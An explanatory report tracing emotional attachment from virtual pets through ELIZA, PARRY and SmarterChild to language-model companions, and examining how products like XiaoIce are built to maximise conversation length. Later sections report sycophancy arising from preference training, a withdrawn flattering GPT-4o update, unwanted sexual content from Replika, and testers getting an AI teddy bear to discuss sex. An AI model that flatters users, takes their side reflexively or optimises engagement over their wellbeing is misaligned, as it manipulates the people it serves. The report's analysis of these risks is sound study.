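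Stern and his colleagues intended people to play with Petz regularly for weeks or months, and they hoped users of their next product, Babyz, would bond with its characters. These characters seemed to learn to walk and talk, but the developers had written all their behaviour in advance, and the user's attention only unlocked it. Donath's fourth behaviour, development, therefore doesn't require a program that learns.

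Stern reprints letters from Petz owners. One had lost a sick chihuahua and could not persuade the family to get another dog. This owner had adopted nine on the computer, and fed and brushed each one every day. A teacher asked how to bring back the class's virtual cat, which had run away because a pupil kept squirting it with water. The other children were angry with that pupil. A third writer described recovering from anorexia because they wanted to see a virtual dog grow up.

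We can't infer the typical customer's experience from these letters, because the company chose which ones to reprint. But they show that some people became strongly attached to a pet that had no body and that they could turn off at any time. Being able to turn the pet off may make attachment less common or less intense, but it doesn't prevent it.

Evidence on whether a physical body matters is mixed. Dodd and colleagues report that researchers found no sign that AIBO, a robot dog, gave more emotional comfort than Nintendogs, a virtual puppy on a handheld console. But in another experiment, researchers showed children aged four to six a stuffed pug and a Nintendogs pug, and asked which one fitted descriptions such as always wanting to play. The children tended to choose the stuffed one, especially for descriptions of a loving connection. Softness may matter more to young children than a physical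 body does.

### Turkle's case for nurturance

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attributes this attachment mostly to dependence, one of Donath's four behaviours. She calls nurturance the "killer app" of bonding with computers. In her account, people who have to care for a digital creature become attached to it, and then begin to imagine that it cares about them in return.

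Turkle also describes "Darwinian buttons", cues such as eye contact or following a person's movement, which make people respond as if they were in a relationship. The robots in her studies gave many of these cues, but the Tamagotchi could neither see its owner nor follow anyone's movement. It had little else to offer, so it is the clearest case for nurturance as a source of attachment.

Turkle and her colleagues sent 30 elementary school children home with Furbies, furry talking robot toys that went on sale in 1998. A Furby at first speaks only "Furbish" and gradually switches to English. The English was built in, but most of the children were convinced they had taught it to the toy. When the toys began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured".

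Refusing a replacement for a broken Furby is better evidence of attachment than saying one likes the toy. A child who only wanted a working Furby would accept any working one, so a child who insists on the broken one values that particular toy. The children's remarks also suggest attachment. When asked whether the Furby was alive, they tended to talk about affection. Katherine, aged five, spoke of loving hers and added, "It likes to sleep with me."

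The study can't show that nurturance was responsible. Every child had the same kind of toy, which talked, moved and had fur as well as needing care, and no comparison group had a Furby that didn't need care. Children can also refuse to part with a worn-out blanket, which needs no care.

Turkle responds to the comparison with a blanket by distinguishing two kinds of attachment. She draws on the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott's idea of "transitional objects", such as teddy bears, which help an infant move from its bond with its mother to relationships with separate people. A teddy bear is passive, so the child supplies its wishes, but when a doll cries or says "Hug me!", the wish seems to come from the doll. Turkle describes this as a shift from projecting feelings onto an object to engaging with a subject, and reports that children called such toys "sort of alive" because of their emotional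 connection to them.

The University of Washington's *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons* (2002) describes a direct comparison of the two kinds of toy, in which the university's researchers observed preschool children with a stuffed dog and with AIBO. The children often cuddled the stuffed dog but also threw it, squashed it and sat on it. They touched AIBO gently, stroking its back and petting it behind the ears, much as children treat a real dog. This fits Turkle's distinction, though the children may also have been gentle because AIBO was unfamiliar and obviously expensive.

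Gentleness is different from affection, however. The children who preferred the stuffed pug to the Nintendogs one thought of the passive toy as the better friend. Turkle may be right that people treat a demanding toy more like a living creature, but wrong that they love it more.

There is also some reason to doubt what children say about caring for virtual pets. Dodd and colleagues describe preschool fieldwork in which the children told their teachers that they enjoyed the caregiving and the responsibility, but were spending their time on the mini-games.

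Turkle also studied whether people stay attached to a machine once they know how it works. In 2001 she and her colleagues introduced 30 children aged 5 to 13 to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. One of Cog's arms happened to be broken, and the children tried to comfort it and offered to sing and dance for it. The robot's main developer then spent about half an hour showing each child the machinery and code that produced its behaviour. Within minutes the children were again treating Cog as a playmate and competing for its attention.

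Adults can respond the same way. Ruth, a 72-year-old nursing home resident whose son had broken off contact with her, decided that Paro, a robot seal, was as sad as she was. She stroked it and told it that life was hard. In Turkle's reading, Ruth comforted herself by comforting the robot. Some AI companions also present themselves as needing comfort.

### AIBO: a pet with an off switch and a funeral

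Sony's robot dog AIBO is the strongest evidence that people can become attached to a pet they can turn off. It went on sale in 1999 for well over $1,000, and the 3,000 units set aside for Japan in one production run sold out in 17 seconds. Donath (2018) explains in *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?* how its developers made it seem sentient. AIBO had internal "emotional states" that affected its reactions, so it might offer a paw to an outstretched hand or ignore it. It responded at once to a loud noise but paused before responding to some other events, as if it were thinking. Owners could reinforce behaviour they liked, and each AIBO became more distinctive over time.

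Some owners played with their AIBO for about an hour on a typical day, and many described it as a member of the family. Sony discontinued the robot in 2006 and stopped repairing it in 2014. Private repairers took over, using parts from AIBOs that no longer worked. In 2015 a Buddhist temple in Chiba Prefecture, Japan, held a funeral for 19 AIBOs. Each wore a tag naming its home town and family, and the head priest prayed for their souls to leave their bodies.

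The funeral is weaker evidence of a bond than it may look to a Western reader. Donath relates it to *kuyō*, Japanese rites in which people thank useful objects such as broken needles, worn-out fans and old glasses. People can take part without believing that a needle has feelings. The owners' descriptions of AIBO are better evidence, since a seamstress would not normally call her needle a member of the family.

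According to Donath, many of the same owners named convenience as an important reason for choosing the robot AIBO over a real dog. They professed to love it, but were pleased that they could switch it off when they went on holiday.

These remarks come from research by Friedman, Kahn and Hagman, who analysed 6,438 posts in online AIBO forums. *Hardware companions?* (2003) reports how often the participants described AIBO in various ways:

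- 75% for technological features, such as being a machine
- 60% for mental states
- 59% for social rapport
- 49% for life-like features

Participants seldom thought that AIBO deserved respect, had rights or was responsible for what it did. People who post in an AIBO forum are enthusiasts, so other buyers were probably less attached.

The low figure for moral standing may explain why the off switch did so little to weaken attachment. An owner who enjoys AIBO's company but thinks he owes it nothing can turn it off without guilt. *Robotic Pets in Human Lives* (Melson, Kahn and colleagues, 2009) brings together three AIBO studies, of 182 owners, 80 preschoolers and 72 older children, and similarly reports that people saw the robot as part machine and part living creature.

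AIBO and the Tamagotchi seem to have won affection in different ways. The Tamagotchi offered almost nothing except its needs, and it beeped constantly to remind its owner of them. AIBO could be left alone for a fortnight, but it had a body, varied behaviour and a personality that seemed to develop. A product may not need to demand attention if it is interesting enough.

### The "Tamagotchi effect"

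People now use "Tamagotchi effect" to mean emotional attachment to a machine, robot or piece of software. The term seems to have spread through press coverage of the toy and the school bans, though it is hard to say who first used it. Few experiments have tested anything under that name, even though it sounds like an established finding in psychology.

*Multi Media e-Learning Software TRIANGLE Case-Study* uses the phrase "Tamagotchi effect" in a different sense. The paper describes an educational quiz game developed from 2001, and lists the effect among three psychological concepts that the game was meant to exploit, along with motivation and incidental learning. There it means a feeling of personal responsibility, which might lead pupils to work harder. A pupil could feel responsible for a character without being fond of it.

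*StudyGotchi* tested a phone app that used a teacher-like character, modelled on the Tamagotchi, to motivate university students in a programming course. The randomised controlled study had mixed results. A teacher is an unusual character to have to keep alive, but the results are still a reason not to assume that the toy's mechanics work wherever designers copy them.

The broader research on virtual pets is also thin. Dodd and colleagues searched nine databases and found 45 works to include, the earliest from 1998. They never use the phrase "Tamagotchi effect". The count of 45 overstates the evidence, because a work could qualify with only one paragraph or section on a virtual pet that somebody had tried. Twenty-two of the works deal with health, habits or learning, and many of those use the pet to get people to exercise or study. Others are essays on consumerism, gender or ethics. The review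 also leaves out robots, and therefore Furby and AIBO, on the grounds that a furry body gives people other reasons to grow fond of a toy.

Few of the results bear directly on attachment. Older people who had a virtual pet on a tablet at home generally enjoyed it, but the researchers worried that they might turn to it instead of other people when lonely. In a study of children and a virtual dog, empathy improved only among those who had never spent time with a real pet. Another project gave people a virtual fish that flourished when they walked more. It drew their attention to how little they walked, but participation declined over time.

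### Grief, and the end of interest

Mourning is the most quoted evidence that people loved their Tamagotchis. Owners set up memorial websites and wrote about their grief, and Dodd and colleagues cite an account of one user's anguish. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek observed that some children killed a classmate's pet by overfeeding it, a form of bullying that depends on the owner caring about the pet. Žižek also blamed the toy for nervous breakdowns and deaths, but his essay is a polemic about modern society and a poor source for medical claims.

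Dodd and colleagues distinguish this grief from grief for an animal, because owners eventually become bored with a virtual pet and its death hurts only while they are still interested. They quote the ethicist Anne O'Rourke, who wrote in 1998 that once the user is bored, the pet's death "is not even noticed". Someone who has lost interest in a real dog would normally still notice that it had died.

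O'Rourke interpreted the toy but did not measure how long owners' feelings lasted, and Dodd and colleagues describe no study that followed owners from the first egg until they stopped playing. Her claim does fit the toy's design. The first Tamagotchi had only a few meals, games and adult forms, and an attentive owner could see most of them within weeks. After that the toy kept beeping but offered nothing new, and an owner who ignored it for a day lost the pet.

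## From ELIZA to companions built on language models

A chatbot can hold people's interest longer than a Tamagotchi can because its users supply much of the material. ELIZA, the earliest well-known example, came thirty years before the Tamagotchi and did little more than repeat users' own words back to them.

### ELIZA: replies made from the user's words

*ELIZA* (1966), by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, describes a program he wrote at MIT, which people used through a typewriter linked to a distant computer. The program replied using rules attached to keywords. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", it found the keyword "you" and tried that word's rules. One had the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), in which each 0 stands for any number of words, so the program split the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching reply rule was WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU. The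 program replaced the 3 with the third part and printed "What makes you think I hate you". It would have handled "admire" or "overcharge" in the same way.

If a sentence contained several keywords, ELIZA used the one with the highest rank. If it contained none, the program printed a noncommittal remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier. In the dialogue that Weizenbaum published, a woman writes that her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA replies "Your boyfriend made you come here". When she mentions her mother, it replies "Tell me more about your family". Near the end she types only "Bullies", which matches no keyword, and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The reply looks perceptive, but the program had only brought back a sentence it had stored earlier.

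Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's rules to make it sound like a psychotherapist, because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum argued that ELIZA's users made the same assumption and so felt heard and understood.

ELIZA's therapist, called DOCTOR, was only one of its sets of rules. *Inventing ELIZA* (Berry, Ciston and colleagues, 2025) also reports evidence in the MIT archives of a mathematics tutor and a parody of Richard Nixon. It counts at least five versions of ELIZA, the last from 1968 or later, and reports that MIT and Harvard used the program in teaching. This contradicts the common story that Weizenbaum soon abandoned it. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* how they got an early version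 running again from a printout in the same archives.

People's reactions to DOCTOR alarmed Weizenbaum. His secretary had watched him work on the program and knew what it was, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reprints his accounts of the incident, including his conclusion that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

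The secretary's request is weak evidence of a delusion that the program understood her, because she may simply not have wanted her boss to read what she typed. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam later objected that he had overlooked the human need behind the request. The published dialogue is also an uncertain guide to what users typed, because somebody edited it. In a draft from March 1965, the woman hopes to get along with her father, not her mother as in the published version.

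The "ELIZA effect" is the tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than they warrant. Users often contribute to it deliberately. Turkle observed that many people avoided questions that would make ELIZA produce nonsense, because they wanted to keep up the illusion that it could respond to them.

### PARRY: a character with moods

ELIZA asked questions but had no fictional biography. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University gave one to their program, which became known as PARRY. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) describes the character as a 28-year-old post office clerk who lives alone, bets on horses and fears that gangsters will take revenge on him after a quarrel with a bookmaker. Colby's team built PARRY to model paranoid thinking, not to keep anyone company.

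PARRY picked most of its replies from lists of ready-made sentences, but its choice depended on three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust, each on a scale from 0 to 20. A threat raised fear and an insult raised anger, according to the formula

new level = old level + rise × (20 − old level).

If an insult has a rise of 0.5 and anger starts at 0, the first insult takes anger to 10 and the second takes it to 15. Anger then falls by 1 after each exchange, so PARRY keeps giving hostile replies for a while after an insult. Fear falls more slowly, and mistrust hardly falls. Interviewers therefore seemed to be talking to someone who remembered how they had treated him.

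*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) tested how convincing PARRY was. Eight psychiatrists interviewed both the program and a real patient by teletype. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to other experts and asked which interview was with the patient. Of the psychiatrists who replied, 21 of 41 were right, as were 32 of 67 computer scientists, which is about as well as they would have done by guessing. But the judges could only read the transcripts, and Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if people expert in both fields questioned it themselves.

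PARRY's role as a paranoid patient also hid its limitations. Such a patient can ignore a question and return to the subject of gangsters without seeming out of character, much as a therapist can ask about boats. When programmers connected PARRY to DOCTOR, neither program could repair the conversation when it broke down. *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR* (Cerf, 1973) reproduces the transcript, in which PARRY says, "It's clear to me if not to you," and DOCTOR swaps the pronouns and replies, "Do you think its likely that not to I?"

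### ALICE and SmarterChild: replies by the thousand

The chatbot ALICE began with a webcam that Richard Wallace, a computer scientist, put online in the 1990s. Visitors could steer the camera by typing commands, and when it broke down, people typed "You're stupid" at it, according to the New York Times' *Approximating Life* (2002). Wallace wondered what would happen if it could answer, and he launched ALICE in November 1995.

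ALICE matched a user's message against stored patterns and printed the paired reply. Some patterns converted one wording into another, so that "Do you know who Socrates is" became "Who is Socrates" and Wallace had to write only one answer. As Wallace explains in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.*, the method was largely ELIZA's, but ALICE had about 40,000 pattern-and-reply pairs, compared with ELIZA's 200. The software logged messages that had no specific reply, and Wallace and volunteers wrote answers to the most common ones first. Because people tend to type the same things, each answer was useful to many users.

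Wallace also tested about 40 opening lines to see which led to the longest conversations. "What is your favorite movie?" came first and a question about the causes of the First World War came last, though he has since lost the data. By 2002 the average conversation with ALICE had grown from three or four exchanges to 20, the *New York Times* reported, and users were telling it about God, their jobs and their private lives. Much later, XiaoIce's designers proposed a similar measure, conversation-turns per session, and XiaoIce averaged 23. The two counts may not be comparable, but they suggest that ALICE's hand-written replies were enough to keep people talking for a long time.

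Wallace estimated from the answers to questions such as "How old are you?" that about half of ALICE's users were under 18. Teenagers were also a large part of the audience for SmarterChild, which ActiveBuddy launched on AOL Instant Messenger in 2001. Users added it to their "buddy list" alongside their friends. According to *SmarterChild* (Hsu, 2025), a history published by the Computer History Museum, the software looked for keywords, asked for clarification if a word such as "Java" was ambiguous, and replied from scripts written by a team that included schoolteachers and a rock musician.

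ActiveBuddy designed SmarterChild to supply stock quotes, sports scores and weather reports, but 97% of users were chatting for fun, which made it a social chatbot in practice two decades before people began to confide in ChatGPT. A rock musician wrote its replies to swearing, such as "are all humans so rude?", and these made the bot more popular. One of its founders, Peter Levitan, told an interviewer that it recognised returning users and "was like your friend", according to BGR's *25 Years Ago, AOL Launched An AI Chatbot Long Before ChatGPT*.

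Hsu gives a peak of over 17 million users and a billion queries a month, or about 60 per user if both figures describe the same month. In VentureBeat's *The trouble with bots*, a founder claims 30 million people, but he is counting buddy lists that included the bot, and some of their owners may have stopped writing to it. The company struggled to make money from its users.

### From stored replies to language models

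A company that scripts its chatbot's replies knows everything the chatbot can say. Hsu notes that SmarterChild could not invent false information or give dangerous advice of its own. But writers have to anticipate what people will type. Developers of later companions gradually gave up control over replies to allow a wider range of conversation.

Microsoft's XiaoIce (2014) is an intermediate case that collected candidate replies from a store of human conversations and from a neural network, then ranked them. Replika followed in 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had already made a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died, and had noticed that strangers confided in it. Early versions of Replika mixed written scripts with neural networks, and the company later moved to large language models. Users could rate individual replies and earned points by chatting, which raised their Replika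 through numbered levels.

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on conversational language models at Google. (Daniel De Freitas is not the De Freitas whose research on companions is cited elsewhere in this report.) Users write most of the characters and have created millions of them, from anime heroes to imaginary therapists.

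In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) borrow a distinction between companions modelled on real people, those with a fixed personality, and those that users can customise. Kuyda's memorial chatbot is an example of the first type, SmarterChild of the second and Replika of the third. Character.AI offered all three on one site.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was a general-purpose assistant, but some users made it a companion by giving it a name and a personality. The extent of this became clear in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model. Many users complained that they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers.

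Large AI companies have also released their own characters. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added "companions" to its Grok assistant, including Ani, a flirtatious anime woman, and Rudi, a red panda. Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram and Messenger. Microsoft took a milder approach in October 2025, giving its Copilot assistant an animated face called Mico.

Muldoon and Parke exclude general-purpose models from their analysis because the companies that make them have different financial incentives from companion companies. Ani makes that distinction harder to apply, since the same company offers an assistant and an AI girlfriend in one app.

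### Do AI companions descend from the Tamagotchi?

The Tamagotchi is often called an ancestor of AI companions. This could mean that people, companies or code carried over from the toy to the companions, that companion designers took ideas from the toy, or only that people respond to both in the same way.

There is little evidence that companion chatbots inherited people, companies or code from virtual pets. The Tamagotchi's program kept a few counters and had no language features for a chatbot to reuse. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had been a journalist and then ran a start-up that made a restaurant-recommendation bot, and Character.AI's founders came from language-model research. One developer, Andrew Stern, did move from virtual pets to conversational characters. He worked on the Petz series and later co-created *Façade* (2005), a game in which the player types to a quarrelling couple.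 But *Façade* is a short drama, and nobody built a companion product out of it.

The ancestry of chatbots is better documented, though later ones mostly inherited ideas and rarely code. Wallace took his method from ELIZA, and XiaoIce's designers put ELIZA in the title of their own history. Hsu reports that Microsoft, which bought SmarterChild's maker in 2006, did not use its technology in the Cortana voice assistant.

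The case for the Tamagotchi's influence is stronger for design ideas. A Replika that gains levels and a Tamagotchi that grows up both turn the user's attention into visible progress. Ani has an affection score that rises and falls with what the user says, rather like the toy's row of happiness hearts. However, Japanese games had such scores before the Tamagotchi existed. In *Tokimeki Memorial* (1994), a high school dating game, the player tried to raise the girls' affection for him, and a girl he neglected could damage his standing with the others. Ani resembles a dating game character much more than a pet. The Tamagotchi may have influenced companion designers, but shared features can't prove it, because the toy and the companions could both have borrowed from the same games.

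Earlier chatbots had versions of the features most central to companions. PARRY had a fictional life and moods that lasted beyond a single reply, and SmarterChild appeared alongside friends in users' contact lists and recognised returning users.

People respond socially to both chatbots and virtual pets, but that response can't have started with the Tamagotchi. The secretary asked for privacy with ELIZA thirty years before the Tamagotchi went on sale. People who insulted Wallace's webcam were reacting to an object that neither talked nor needed care. Muldoon and Parke attribute such reactions to a general human readiness to treat things as social, and cite the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. Alief would explain how someone can know that ELIZA is a program and still want to be alone with it.

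After that first reaction, people treat virtual pets and chatbots differently. Tamagotchi owners fed and cleaned a pet that said almost nothing, and they worried about what would happen if they stopped. ELIZA's users talked about themselves and could leave without anything happening to it. AI companions also answer their users and seldom need anything from them. Turkle argues that people love virtual pets because caring for something creates a bond, but that explanation can't simply be applied to a chatbot that requires no care. The virtual pet is therefore better described as a relative of the AI companion than as its ancestor.

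### Where the two lines meet: AI pets and AI toys

Some recent products combine different features of both. Casio's Moflin, a small furry robot that went on sale in the United States in October 2025, belongs with the pets. It squeaks and wriggles but doesn't talk, and its software adapts its behaviour to how its owner handles it. Unlike the original Tamagotchi, it cannot starve while its owner is on holiday and only needs charging afterwards.

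Talking AI toys are closer to chatbots than to virtual pets. The American company Curio sells soft toys that send a child's speech to a language model and read out the reply. Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, worked the same way until November 2025, when OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access after testers got the bear to discuss sex. Children can cuddle these toys like any soft toy, but don't have to feed them or treat them for illness.

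Sweekar, which the company Takway showed at the CES trade fair in Las Vegas in January 2026, is the nearest thing to a Tamagotchi that converses. It starts as an egg, physically grows, and needs its owner to feed and look after it. It uses language models to talk and to remember its owner. Takway's design reverses the usual order of the two kinds of bond, care and conversation. The young Sweekar needs care and can barely speak, while the adult can hold a conversation and doesn't need constant attention.

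## How companion products are designed to form a bond

Companies that make AI companions seldom publish how their products work, but Microsoft did for XiaoIce. Zhou and colleagues built it to form long-term emotional connections with its users. They describe each of its parts and report tests of several. Today's companions use a single language model to do many of the jobs those parts did.

### How XiaoIce chose a reply

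Zhou and colleagues reproduce a conversation with a young man who is nervous about singing in a company competition. XiaoIce says its idol is Ashin, the singer of the band Mayday. Later the man writes, "I don't like him, neither dislike him."

The software first rewrote the message so that it made sense on its own, replacing "him" with "Ashin". Classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories, then labelled its topic, intent, emotion and opinion. The software combined these labels with what it had stored about the user, namely that he was a quiet, serious 25-year-old salesman who liked music.

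The same module then specified XiaoIce's reply, including its topic, mood and opinion. It also determined whether XiaoIce would lead or listen. XiaoIce suggested a new topic if the conversation had stalled and encouraged the user to go on if they were talking freely.

A dialogue manager next chose one of XiaoIce's skills. It sent ordinary text to Core Chat, the general conversation skill, and photographs to a skill that commented on images. Very negative emotion could trigger a comforting skill, which ran in over 50 million conversations. If several skills fitted, the manager compared their confidence scores and priorities and avoided switching skills too often.

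XiaoIce's Core Chat ranked up to 400 candidate replies from a database of earlier conversations and up to 20 more that a neural network wrote. By 2018, about 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations with users.

Another component, the topic manager, checked for warning signs of boredom, such as short messages like "OK" or "go on", or a reply from XiaoIce that only repeated the user's words. It then searched for a fresh, popular topic that suited the user's interests. The nervous singer wrote "Ah! Boring" and, soon afterwards, that he was going to bed. XiaoIce brought up a song by Ashin and played it for him, and he stayed to ask about concerts.

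Zhou and colleagues tested several of these parts by comparing versions of XiaoIce with and without them. The topic manager raised the average number of conversation turns per session in Core Chat by 0.5 over a month. Adding the neural network and another source of replies also raised it by 0.5 in two weeks.

XiaoIce's empathy module, the part most directly concerned with feelings, made no significant difference to conversation turns per session (CPS). Zhou and colleagues still judged it a success because XiaoIce's active users on the social network Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. This is weak evidence that the module helped, because they don't report how many users XiaoIce would have gained without it, and they count every subscriber as active.

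### Choosing a character

XiaoIce's designers also used data to choose its persona for the Chinese messaging app WeChat. They examined the conversations of millions of people and ruled out as models those who swore, bullied others or made inappropriate requests. Most of the remaining people were young women, so the designers made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny, and who knew a great deal without showing off.

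This method identified people who were polite online. It didn't test which character users would become fond of, and they might have liked a polite middle-aged male character just as much.

A persona also has to be consistent. Zhou and colleagues give an example of a chatbot with no persona that said it was 16 and then said it was 18. XiaoIce always said it was 18, and when a user asked whether it had been 18 the year before, it replied that it had wished to stay 18 forever.

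Muldoon and Parke object to how often companions are presented as young women. They argue that companies use stereotypes of women as caring and compliant to make companions more appealing, and that users may come to expect the same of human partners. They cite research on Replika users in which men enjoyed "training" an ideal girlfriend but also wanted her to be a little spontaneous and sassy. Donath similarly argues that a virtual pet that always obeys seems like only a machine.

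### Conversation as a series of decisions

Zhou and colleagues describe conversation mathematically as a Markov decision process, a standard model for making choices one after another. At turn *t*, the software is in a state *s*ₜ, which includes the user's message, the conversation so far and the labels for emotion and personality. It then makes two choices:

skill: *o*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ)

reply: *a*ₜ = πₒ(*s*ₜ)

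Here π is the rule for choosing a skill, and πₒ is that skill's own rule for choosing a reply. The user's response brings a reward and a new state. In the simplest version, each exchange earns a reward of 1, so a conversation of *T* exchanges earns *T*. The best rules are those that maximise

E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T] = E[*T*] = expected CPS,

where E means the average over many conversations.

Because the rewards add up over time, a reply can be worth making even if it has little immediate effect. Mentioning Ashin was risky because the user might have disliked him, but the answer gave the software information about the user's taste, which it could use to choose a song later.

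The score does not measure how the user feels afterwards. If a sad user cheers up after five exchanges and goes out to meet a friend, the score is 5, but if the user stays in and talks for 40 exchanges, it is 40. Zhou and colleagues addressed this danger with separate rules. For example, XiaoIce could suggest sleep to someone who started a long conversation at two in the morning.

The designers wrote many of the rules by hand and improved them by trial and error, rather than solving the equation and using the solution. They concede that the value of a single mathematical framework for building such a system remains unproved. The formula is best read as a statement of their goal.

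### The same jobs in a language-model companion

A language model can do much of this work without separate modules, because it has learned from human writing how people respond to sadness, jokes and boredom.

| Job | XiaoIce | Language-model companion |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a stable character | A stored profile, and a filter for unsuitable replies | Instructions placed before the conversation, or extra training on examples of the character |
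| Know the user | A profile of age, interests and personality | Notes saved from earlier conversations |
| Respond to mood | Classifiers and a description of the reply wanted | The model's own continuation of the text |
| Keep the conversation going | A topic manager | Questions the model has learned to ask, or instructions to ask them |
| Seem present | Live voice conversation | Voice calls, animated avatars and generated photographs |

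**Name and persona.** A name gives people someone to address. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) reviews an experiment in which a chatbot named Jamie that wrote informally gave people a stronger sense of social presence than one with a machine-like name and formal language. This in turn strengthened their emotional connection with the company. But a pooled analysis of 108 samples found that human-like features had only moderate effects on people's willingness to use a product. Usefulness and apparent intelligence explained more of the effect than rapport did.

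Borges and Gill argue that an agent's place among the user's contacts now matters more than how it behaves in the chat window. Borges built an agent called Liv on Anthropic's Claude, gave it a phone number and added it to group chats with his friends. One friend was hurt that Liv had not reacted to a photograph of her baby. Borges wrote, "She's a tool, I keep telling myself. She doesn't feel like one." The evidence is his two months with Liv and interviews with 12 people who met the agent, so it can't separate the effect of the phone number from that of the name or personality.

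**Memory.** Stored notes let a companion refer to the user's life, which makes its replies seem less generic. Muldoon and Parke argue that this growing personal knowledge creates familiarity and a sense of interdependence. It also makes leaving harder, because a new companion would know nothing about the user. The argument is reasonable, but they offer no experiment comparing the same companion with and without memory.

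**Empathy and validation.** Companions tend to acknowledge feelings and take the user's side. Muldoon and Parke report thousands of positive app reviews, many praising companions for being non-judgemental and emotionally steady. These reviews show what satisfied customers value, but can't establish whether constant agreement is good for them. XiaoIce's empathy module didn't make people talk longer.

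A companion may share personal details, such as its childhood, its tastes or a bad day, which could encourage the user to confide in return. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people matched the intimacy of what others told them, and in which strangers grew closer by answering increasingly personal questions. In another study, confiding in a chatbot had emotional effects comparable to confiding in a person. These findings support the idea, but the studies didn't directly test the effect of a bot's invented biography.

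Zhou and colleagues say live voice conversation, which let the user and XiaoIce speak at the same time, made sessions much longer. But average CPS stayed at 23 when they introduced it. Voice sessions may have lasted longer without containing more exchanges, or the many other changes may have hidden the effect.

**Unprompted messages** are the companion feature most like the Tamagotchi's beep. XiaoIce offered to tell the nervous singer when Ashin's concert tickets went on sale, which gave it a useful reason to write first. Other messages more plainly serve the company. Muldoon and Parke describe users who received unrequested messages about a connection that "blurs the lines between friendship and romance".

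Many apps are free to start but charge for romance, sexual content or a richer personality. Some users received a voice message they had to pay to hear, with a note in which the companion called sending it "a bit intimate". Muldoon and Parke also cite an analysis of Replika's Google Play reviews that found about 800 reports of unwanted sexual content, some from users who had told the bot to stop. Unhappy customers are more likely to write such reviews, so the number doesn't show how common the problem was.

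When Replika's maker briefly removed erotic role-play in early 2023, some users were so distressed that forum moderators posted suicide-prevention information. The companions kept their names and avatars, which suggests that the bond depended on how they behaved.

### How training can produce a companion by accident

A company can also get companion-like behaviour without designing for it. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has quarrelled with her sister. Reply A agrees that the sister was unfair and asks to hear more, while reply B suggests that the sister may have a point. Suppose also that 60% of users prefer A.

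Developers commonly turn such choices into a score *r* for each reply, using the formula

P(users prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

A 60% preference corresponds to a difference in score of about 0.41. The developers then train the model to earn high scores while staying fairly close to its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(*r*/β),

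where a small β allows the model to change a lot. If A and B were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, A becomes about 58 times as likely as B. The model now gives the agreeable reply about 98% of the time, although four users in ten preferred the other one.

The numbers are invented and real training is less tidy, but the example shows how training can turn a mild preference into something the chatbot does almost every time. The chatbot can end up taking the user's side against her family without anyone having decided that it should.

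The same thing can happen if the score depends on whether users come back. People may return because the chatbot helped them, because they enjoyed it or because they find it hard to stop, and the score rewards all three equally.

XiaoIce's image-commenting skill is a documented case of training on engagement. The designers automatically rated millions of comments by how often users continued the conversation afterward, and described the top-rated ones as empathetic, so in practice "empathetic" meant likely to get a reply. The skill doubled expected CPS (conversation turns per session) in conversations that contained images.

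General-purpose assistants face the same pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the problem because such ratings can favour agreeable replies.

It is less certain how much companion-like behaviour comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) conclude in *INTIMA* that the behaviour emerges from this tuning, but they tested only finished models and didn't compare them with the same models before tuning. Some of the behaviour may come from the human writing the models first learned from.

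Warmth and flattery may also be separable. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that they come from different behaviours in the model and that the company can train and test them independently (*The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*, 2025). If so, a company could build a friendly assistant that doesn't flatter its users.

### Subscriptions, advertising and the dispute over incentives

How a company earns money affects which of these behaviours it has reason to encourage. A business funded by advertising earns more with every hour of conversation. A subscription business needs customers to renew, but extra hours bring in no more money and add to its computing bill, so it benefits most from a user who is attached enough to keep paying but doesn't talk all day.

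Most companion apps currently depend on subscriptions. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that the apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use, and that advertising could raise this fivefold. At that rate, the $9.99 that Character.AI charges for a month equals 333 hours of conversation, or about 11 hours a day. Few people talk that much, so most of the hours probably come from users who pay nothing, and they are the obvious audience for advertising.

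Companions may be effective at selling products. Rinna, the Japanese version of XiaoIce, sent users grocery coupons when a conversation suggested they needed something. Zhou and colleagues report that people took up these offers much more often than those from coupon sites or ordinary advertising campaigns.

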